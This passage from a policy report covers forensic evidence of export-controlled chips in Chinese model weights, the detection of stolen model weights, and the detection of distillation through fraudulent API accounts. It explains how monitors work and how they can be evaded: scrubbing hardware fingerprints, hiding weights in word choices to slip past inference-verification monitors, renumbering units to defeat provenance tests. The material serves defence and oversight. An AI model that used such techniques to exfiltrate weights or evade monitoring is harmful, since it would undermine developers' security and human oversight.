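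The chip count depends heavily on those assumptions. DePue's middle estimate of 1,250 chips for seven weeks is 8,750 chip-weeks. The same work would take 250 chips about eight months, or 4,500 chips about two weeks. If the chips ran at 20% of their rated speed instead of 35%, finishing in seven weeks would take about 2,200 of them. His full range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500 chips, and The Vanguard reports that the authors are not confident in their counts.

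Press accounts often leave out this uncertainty, and their totals are sometimes inconsistent. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five largest runs, and puts the total hardware cost at more than $500 million. Mahadik reports that DePue priced the chips at roughly $70,000 each. At that price, 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, and $500 million would buy only about 7,100.

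The estimates can at least be compared with earlier press allegations. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwells. By DePue's central estimate, those chips could have trained V4-Flash in a little over four weeks. The roughly 2,300 that INF Tech reportedly rented in Indonesia could have done it slightly faster. A small rented cluster is therefore enough for a model of this size, though perhaps not for the largest ones.

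### Where were the chips?

Every B300 has the same number of processing units, so the pattern can't identify a particular chip. The H200 experiment on location checks used a different kind of fingerprint that could distinguish individual chips. The weights don't contain a serial number, so investigators can't use them to look up a sale or find out who owned the chips.

Published weights also don't reveal where the chips were. In February 2026 a US official claimed that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in a cluster at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The readings for V4-Flash and V4-Pro support the claim about Blackwells but would be the same if the cluster were in Malaysia. Kratsios specified GB300s in his allegation about Moonshot. This is consistent with DePue's reading of Kimi K3,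 which pointed to GB200s or GB300s, but that reading can't show whether the chips were in China or Thailand.

Whether anyone broke the law depends largely on where the chips were and who owned them. Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 requires a licence to export covered chips to any company, anywhere in the world, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But a Chinese developer might have rented the same chips from a Malaysian company. The November rule on such rentals took effect after the developers had released all six models, although BIS claims that its older rules already barred some rentals.

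The paper says it does not establish a violation, but it notes that nobody has reported a US licence for these companies to receive Blackwells, which makes an ordinary licensed purchase unlikely.

### Who has checked the analysis?

DePue says that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers and have accused Chinese companies of copying their models. The researchers' anonymity and possible bias matter less than they would if the claim rested on a confidential source, because anyone can download the weights and rent a B300 to repeat the main test.

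Soha cites an assessment by New Runtime, another outlet, of how much outsiders could check as of 14 November, two days after publication. The public code came with data for five sets of weights, but not for V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers reviewers the scripts, selected rows and test results on request. V4-Flash should be the easiest result to confirm, since it has hundreds of exact rows. V4-Pro will be harder to check until outsiders have the seed and rows that DePue used.

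The Vanguard found no comment on the analysis from the companies it names. Nvidia's best-known denial predates the analysis and concerns a different claim. In December 2025, Nvidia dismissed as "far-fetched" a report that smugglers had dismantled Blackwell chips in foreign data centres and sent them to DeepSeek (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*). That denial is compatible with DePue's findings, because DeepSeek could have rented the chips or acquired them another way.

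### Models that reveal nothing

DePue could not recover such a pattern from V4.1-Flash, a later DeepSeek model. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the US official who spoke in February had expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its next model. If DeepSeek tried to remove them from V4-Flash, it left traces in hundreds of rows. It may have removed them more thoroughly from V4.1-Flash, or it may have changed its software for unrelated reasons.

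Hiding the pattern would be easy now that developers know about it. They could overwrite the unused rows before publishing, although the weaker resemblance in other weights might survive. Creating the starting values on a CPU would be safer, because a CPU doesn't divide the work as a GPU does. A developer could also imitate a Hopper chip, because the layout is only a number in a calculation. DePue simulated different layouts in software for his search. A Hopper reading from a model released after November 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about the hardware than one from an older model. A Blackwell reading remains informative, because a Chinese developer has little reason to fake one.

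Developers that keep their weights private don't need these tricks, because the method compares individual numbers in the weights file, which customers who can only send questions to the model never see. An inspector could run the same test on a closed model if the developer agreed to share the file or a government compelled it to.

Another possible approach uses a model's outputs. Different chips and software settings round numbers slightly differently. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments with dozens of set-ups. Results within a fixed set-up were almost always identical down to the last bit, while changing the set-up could produce consistent differences. These differences could help a monitor check which hardware ran the model, but the model may have been trained on quite different hardware. The monitor would also normally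 need the weights to reproduce the answer on a known chip.

For open models, DePue's method helps fill a gap in the public record. Hugging Face could find no public sign of which chips had trained more than 40% of the widely downloaded models it examined. Some of those models may still contain their starting values, and their developers can't change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

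## How would the theft of model weights be noticed?

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and won't file an export declaration. The developer is therefore likely to be the first to detect the theft, provided that its computers recorded the copying and someone noticed. If nobody did, the theft may still be detected when the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, because statistical tests can show that one model was derived from another.

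No government or developer is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because a victim may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but did not tell the public or the FBI because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

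Disclosure rules have since tightened, but unevenly. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably not have to be reported under that law.

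### What the developer's records can show

A server has to read the weights file before it can run the model, so a read alone is not suspicious. If a developer starts 1,000 servers in a day, the logs will show 1,000 legitimate reads, and a theft may add only one more. A useful alert has to be based on who requested the file, from which machine, and where the data went next. Even then, it can miss an intruder who uses a real engineer's account. The logs should also be sent to a separate system that an intruder who controls the storage server cannot reach.

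Alerts work better when few people and machines have a reason to read the weights file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, list 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. They recommend keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

A developer can also plant decoys, such as a file falsely labelled as the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so almost any attempt to read it deserves an investigation. Decoys are cheap and cause few false alarms, but they catch only intruders who are still searching for the weights, not those who already know which file the servers load.

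### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of a weights file gives the developer time to react. Sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

| Data to send | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The same model compressed to a tenth | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |

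Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had typically been inside for 11 days before anyone detected them. To make a terabyte of weights take that long to upload, a developer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 8.4 megabits per second. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model can compress the weights first, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers making weights harder to compress as well as limiting uploads.

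When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it had adopted limits on outgoing data and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the weights. But it did not claim that its policy at the time would stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework ties its recommendations to RAND's five security levels, the highest of which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND warned that protecting weights from such attackers would take much more investment over several years.

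Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. To notice that, the developer would need other records, such as logs of devices plugged into its machines.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A server that runs a model has to send data out to answer customers. If it produces 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, it would need about 290 days to send a terabyte of weights at that rate, even if it sent nothing else. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have to send readable answers and encode the weights in them, for example by choosing between two equally plausible words to signal a 0 or a 1. If the hidden data amounted to 1% of the text, one server would need about 79 years, but 1,000 compromised servers could finish in about a month.

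*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether answers came from the model running normally, which limits how much data an intruder can hide in them. A trusted server can rerun the same prompt and compare the answers. But the answers sometimes differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because small rounding differences can change a word.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with this by adding up weak evidence over many answers. In a simplified example, 10% of an honest server's answers fail to match the trusted server's, compared with 15% of a compromised server's. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each mismatch and by about 0.94 after each match. On an honest server, the score tends to shrink and has at most a one in 1,000 chance of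 reaching 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. On the compromised server, it would typically reach 1,000 after roughly 600 answers.

This guarantee holds only if the honest traffic used to set the 10% figure is typical of later traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested an intruder who changes a word only when two options are almost tied, which is when honest servers are most likely to disagree. This intruder is harder to catch but has fewer places to hide data.

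### The engineer who copied Google's files

The closest documented case at a major AI developer involved confidential files instead of weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. According to the indictment, he spent about a year, starting in May 2022, copying text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid Google's checks on outgoing data.

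Google did not detect any of Ding's uploads until December 2023, about 18 months after the first, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

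The logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had a reason to search them until Google learned about the start-up. Programmes to detect insider theft try to catch it earlier by combining records that look harmless separately. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A system that compared badge scans with the location of his laptop could have detected the mismatch.

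Limits on outgoing data would be more likely to catch an employee stealing weights than one stealing documents, as Ding did. His documents were small enough to paste into a notes application and pass as ordinary work, while weights can take up a terabyte.

### Comparing two files

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked it. He said Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the link between Miqu and Llama 2 from the weights alone. A developer could use the same test to compare the weights in a suspect file with its own.

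The test starts from the assumption that the two models are independent, meaning that each began from its own random starting values. It calculates a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely. A very small p-value is strong evidence that one model descends from the other, or that both descend from a third.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to patterns in the text. Their numbering is arbitrary, so if two developers train models separately, there is no reason to expect unit 500 in one to resemble unit 500 in the other. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, changes the units but keeps their order, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned copy will usually resemble unit 500 in the original more than it resembles any other unit in the original.

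Zhu and colleagues pair the units in one model with the most similar units in the other and check whether their numbers agree. They use Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference between the two numbers in a pair. If every unit is paired with the unit of the same number, r is 1. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely and r is usually close to 0. With five units, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 120 tries, but with thousands it is practically impossible. The test combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

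The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-weight design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test identified all of them. One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third as much as Llama 2's original training. When the researchers compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88, which is consistent with chance.

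The test treats a distilled model as independent because its developer started from new random values and copied only the outputs. A match is therefore evidence that someone copied the weights file itself. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the biases created by a model's random starting values remain detectable after training.

### Disguising a stolen file

A thief can defeat this test by renumbering the units, which need not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to deal with renumbering. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a thief must renumber both in the same way to keep the model working properly. The second test matches the units by each set separately and checks whether the two matchings agree.

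This test also found every related pair of models, and its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. But it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee. Even 141 independent trials without a false match would be consistent with a false-match rate of about 2%, and these pairs are not fully independent because they share models. In another experiment, the researchers replaced and retrained part of each of the 32 layers in a descendant of Llama 2, one layer at a time, and the test still found the connection every time.

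Compression and merging need not hide a model's origin either. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reduces each model to about 4,000 numbers that don't depend on how its units are numbered, and treats two models as a match if the distance between their numbers is below 24. A copy of Llama 2 stored with 4 bits per weight was 0.016 from the original, and Llemma, after long additional training, was 12.7 away. A version of Llama 2 that had lost most of its weights was 23.3 away, just below the limit.

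On a benchmark of 65 models, the method classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the limit of 24 to maximise accuracy on the same benchmark. However, any limit between 22 and 26 kept accuracy above 99%. The method also recognised all three parents of a merged model, which is made by combining the weights of several others. It missed another merged model that contained only a small share of the original's weights.

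### Questioning a model behind an interface

If the thief sells access to the model but doesn't release the file, the developer can test the model only by sending it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the original model's training data. Models predict passages from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the passages before training, finding this pattern in the suspect model is evidence of copying, because an independent model's predictions should not depend on that order.

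The developer sends the suspect model a sample of these passages and measures the probability the model assigns to each one. The developer then uses Spearman's correlation again, between those probabilities and the passages' places in the training order. The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. At 64 tokens per passage, 5 million tokens give about 78,000 passages, enough for a correlation of 0.02 to produce a p-value of about one in 100 million.

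Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, including some that other developers had made by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. The p-value was one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. Among descendants of the Pythia model family, the three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that the documentation for a widely used research model names the wrong version of its training data.

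The test still worked after much longer training, but it needed more data. One model had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens since its pass through the data the researchers were looking for, and they needed 256 million tokens of questions to get a p-value below one in 10,000.

A frontier developer might hesitate to use this method, because it would have to send a suspected thief part of its own training data. Many services also return only text, not probabilities, but the researchers still got low p-values when they estimated the probabilities roughly from the text. The largest models they tested had 12 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

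*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly but consistently, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A teacher might suspect copying when two pupils share the same unusual mistakes. In one example, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10.

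The test covered 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With the threshold set to allow false alarms for 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of the related ones. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the test, and a thief who knew that the questions came from a public exam set could train the model to answer them differently.

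*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests of a model's weights identify its origin better than tests of its answers, because the calculations that turn weights into answers discard information.

### How much to trust the reported error rates

Question-only tests can perform very differently when other researchers try them. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their method, LLMPrint, on about 700 variants of five models. Using only the text of the answers, LLMPrint found 81% to 98% of related models, depending on the original model and how it had been changed, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.5%. In the *Stemma* comparison, it found only 7% of related models at a 1% false-alarm rate.

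Part of the difference probably comes from the format of the questions. For many pairs in the *Stemma* comparison, the researchers prepared the test by giving the original model plain text but questioned the suspect model in a chat format. When they used plain text for both, the best rival method found 81.6% of related models, much closer to Stemma's 89.8%. A developer investigating a commercial chatbot would often face the harder test, with mismatched formats, because it can't choose the chatbot's format. Stemma's result also needs checking by researchers who did not design the test.

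Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a broad search. A developer that tests 1,000 unrelated models and one stolen copy should expect about ten false alarms, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being the stolen one. The developer could treat the flagged models as leads and look for other evidence, such as a login in its access logs from the company behind one of them. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should use Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

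Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a method that searches many possible ancestors of a model at once. Their tests used models from a collection of 455 public ones. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and returned an average of 2.1 models. Its formal guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, but an accused company would worry more about the chance of a model being wrongly named as one.

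### False claims of ownership

A dishonest accuser can also manipulate some tests. *SELF* demonstrates an attack on an earlier method, HuRef, which compares how two models process a chosen piece of text. The researchers searched for text that would make Llama 2 look like Qwen1.5-7B, an unrelated model from Alibaba, and raised the measured similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A court could prevent this by having a neutral expert choose the text, or by relying on a test that doesn't use any.

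The training-order test has a similar weakness if the accuser can invent the order. The accuser could query the rival's model first, sort some passages by the probability that model assigns them, and present the result as its own training record. The test would then give a low p-value whether or not the rival had copied the accuser's model.

A genuine match also does not show who copied whom. A company could download a rival's published model, fine-tune it, and claim to have made the original. A developer can easily guard against both problems in advance by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for both its weights and its training order. It can then leave the hashes with a third party that records the date. This would show that the files existed before the dispute, though not that the developer had made the model honestly.

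A developer must also show that the copy was unauthorised. Miqu, for example, descends from Llama 2, but this doesn't show that Llama 2 was stolen, because Meta had published its weights. For a closed model, the developer would need records of every customer, contractor and cloud company that had lawful access. Forensic watermarks, which are small deliberate differences between copies, could narrow the search for the source by showing which copy leaked.

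### If the thief keeps the model private

None of these comparisons is possible if a state runs the stolen model only on its own closed networks. An intelligence agency could use it to translate intercepted messages or find flaws in foreign software without giving outsiders a file or an interface to test. The data centre would look the same from above whether it was running a stolen model or a domestic one.

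Text that the agency publishes, such as propaganda, might still reveal the theft. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to identify a model from its writing alone. One version of their test counts phrases that also appear in the training data and needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. The other can work with a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the data in different orders. In experiments with very small models, that version stopped working after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data. Editing the text or mixing it with text from other models would make the test harder still.

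Foreign intelligence could provide evidence that the developer can't collect. An agency might recruit someone who works with the stolen model, intercept messages about it, or find the file on a foreign server. If the thief had not altered the file, its hash would match that of the developer's file, so the agency could confirm the theft without asking the developer for the weights. If the thief had fine-tuned the model, the agency would need both the stolen file and the original, and a test like that of Zhu and colleagues.

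Outsiders have sometimes seen an intrusion before the victim fully understood it. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had penetrated Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera. The Dutch reportedly warned the Americans about the group's attack on the State Department. Mandiant found that more than half of the organisations in its 2024 cases first learned of an intrusion from someone outside.

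From such a warning, a developer could learn which logs to search, as Google did from the news of Ding's start-up. The warning might never become public evidence, because an agency that explains how it knows about a stolen file risks losing its access to the thief.

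## How is copying a model through its outputs detected?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. No chips cross a border, and the developer's servers send out only what they would send any customer. The developer's best chance of noticing is to check its records of which customers sent which prompts.

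### From answers to a trained model

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

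In this kind of training, the student (the model that learns) predicts each word of a saved answer, and the software adjusts the student's weights to make the word in that answer more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher model would. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

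A developer can also use the model it is copying to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against a set of criteria. With such grades, a developer can have its own model attempt a problem many times and train it to favour the attempts that scored well.

Developers also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. According to the Reuters investigation, it isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. An accuser therefore has to show more than that one model learned from another. For example, it might show that a company broke terms it had accepted, or used false identities and stolen payment cards to get access.

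### One customer behind thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a limit on each account's use might not have exposed them.

The developer has to look for links between accounts instead. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated their timing. Repeated prompts are another clue. A single request for an expert data analyst's report is harmless, but Anthropic describes hundreds of accounts sending variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill.

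These links suggest that the accounts belong together but don't show who is behind them. To find out, Anthropic relied mainly on metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

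The metadata, if Anthropic read it correctly, is much stronger evidence than the timing, because any heavy user might switch quickly to a better model. Outsiders can't check that reading, because Anthropic described the metadata but didn't publish it. Publishing it could expose customers' data and show distillers what to hide. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so its account alone shouldn't count as proof.

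Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users often go through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. These services' customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, so using a proxy doesn't prove distillation. Some sellers recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person, so the person using a verified account may not be the one who passed the check.

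### When the traffic looks normal

Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. That is less than 1% of the number Anthropic reported in February, and Anthropic's later figures are even larger. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
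|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | None | No count | |

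The totals cover periods too different in length for a fair ranking. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of about 860,000 exchanges is more than half of Alibaba's. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account, which should stand out. Moonshot's traffic was harder to spot. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers to them as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. The requests would also have lacked the repetition that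 Anthropic describes as typical of distillation, because real customers had written them.

A company can avoid a developer's monitoring almost entirely by buying saved conversations with its model. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. Those people were asking their own questions, so their traffic would contain no sign of SenseTime. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned about the purchases.

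Small projects can also escape notice, because a single account could collect the 5,000 answers the Shanghai researchers used without sending more requests than an ordinary customer does.

### The White House memo and the September advisory

The White House addressed this kind of copying in a memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. CNAS (2026) quotes the memo's finding that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the memo's author, Kratsios, said the government would share information about these attempts with American AI companies. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department also sent a cable asking diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments.

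On 8 September America's National Security Agency (NSA), FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a more detailed joint advisory, AA26-251A. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

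SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory's claims about which American models were used to train which Chinese ones. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

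Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly confirm the claim about Fable. It mentions one distillation case involving one of Anthropic's most advanced models, but the only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. According to the report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models.

The dates in the claim about DeepSeek are also puzzling. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1 and targeted models including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those three models existed. Those models could only have contributed to the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

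This matters because the agencies also say DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, and only some versions of GPT-4 on the list are old enough to have affected it.

The agencies disclosed much about methods and targets, but little that would let outsiders check who was responsible. SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. They said only that it was likely aware of them. The NSA may have intelligence that it can't publish, but some of the advisory could also come from the developers. For example, the agencies repeat that MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The advisory and Anthropic's reports therefore shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

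### Sharing clues between rivals

The agencies recommend that developers watch for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and groups of accounts with synchronized activity. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find.

Zhipu's alleged campaign shows why sharing information between developers could help. Anthropic says Zhipu had another American company's model solve computer-security problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. The other company would have seen a customer solving security exercises, while Anthropic would have seen a customer grading them. Together, they could have recognised that the customer was producing training data.

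Outside companies have noticed suspicious activity before. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical clues with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. But SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who should organise wider sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Competitors have reason to be careful about sharing information on their customers.

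Another recommendation is to make answers to suspected distillers less useful for training without alerting them, for instance by providing less reasoning or varying the style. This could also harm an honest company that runs large tests, which would have no way of knowing why its results had got worse.

### Testing the copied model

The weights comparison that linked Miqu to Llama 2 can't detect distillation, so an investigator has to look for similar behaviour, which has many innocent causes. If a chatbot introduces itself as Claude, its developer may have distilled Claude, or may have trained the chatbot on web pages full of conversations with Claude. Two good models will also often solve a programming problem similarly because it has only a few sensible solutions. Shared mistakes are better evidence of distillation, but both models could have learned them from the same public text.

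The forwarding that Anthropic describes could also produce a false match. A tester who questioned Kimi through Moonshot's service might have received Claude's own answer, even if Moonshot had never trained Kimi on anything from Claude. With a published model, the tester can avoid this by running the weights on their own computers.

A developer could get stronger evidence by planting a marker in its model's answers. Suppose it picks 1,000 kinds of question, each with two equally good ways to phrase the answer. For each kind, it secretly tosses a coin to choose the phrasing that suspected accounts will receive. An unrelated model should use the chosen phrasing for about 500 of the 1,000 kinds. If the suspect model uses it for 560, the probability of 560 or more matches by chance is roughly one in 10,000. Shared training data can't easily explain the result, because nobody outside the developer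 knew which phrasings were chosen.

Even then, the marker would show only that the suspect model was trained on the answers. Its developer could have bought them from a reseller without knowing how the reseller got them. A distiller could also remove the marker by rewriting the answers before training. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers have worked on hiding signs of distillation in the student model.

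### What China denies

China's Commerce Ministry called the September allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory did give details about models and methods, but it's fair to complain that it lacked records others could examine.

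The ministry also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. These statements defend distillation in general more than they deny that the six companies distilled American models. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

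### How much did the student learn?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford calls the size of the effect "unclear and disputed". He explains that adding another model's answers to an existing training process is difficult and doesn't always improve the result.

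If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3, about 900 times as many. Distilled answers on that scale couldn't replace the text from which a model first learns language and facts. But developers use them mostly in the later stages of training, where a much smaller amount of good material can improve skills such as coding.

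The best test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the American answers and one without, and compare their abilities. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It gives no figures, and such research can show only what a company could have gained from the answers, not what it did gain.

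## What evidence would an international AI agreement use?

American officials looking for smuggled chips start with the records of companies that they mostly trust and can compel to cooperate. Those records would not be enough for an international agreement to limit AI, because the United States would be under suspicion too. China would not accept Nvidia's sales figures as proof that no secret American project had bought chips, and Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's figures. Supplier reports would still be useful, but someone would have to check them.

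### Three proposals

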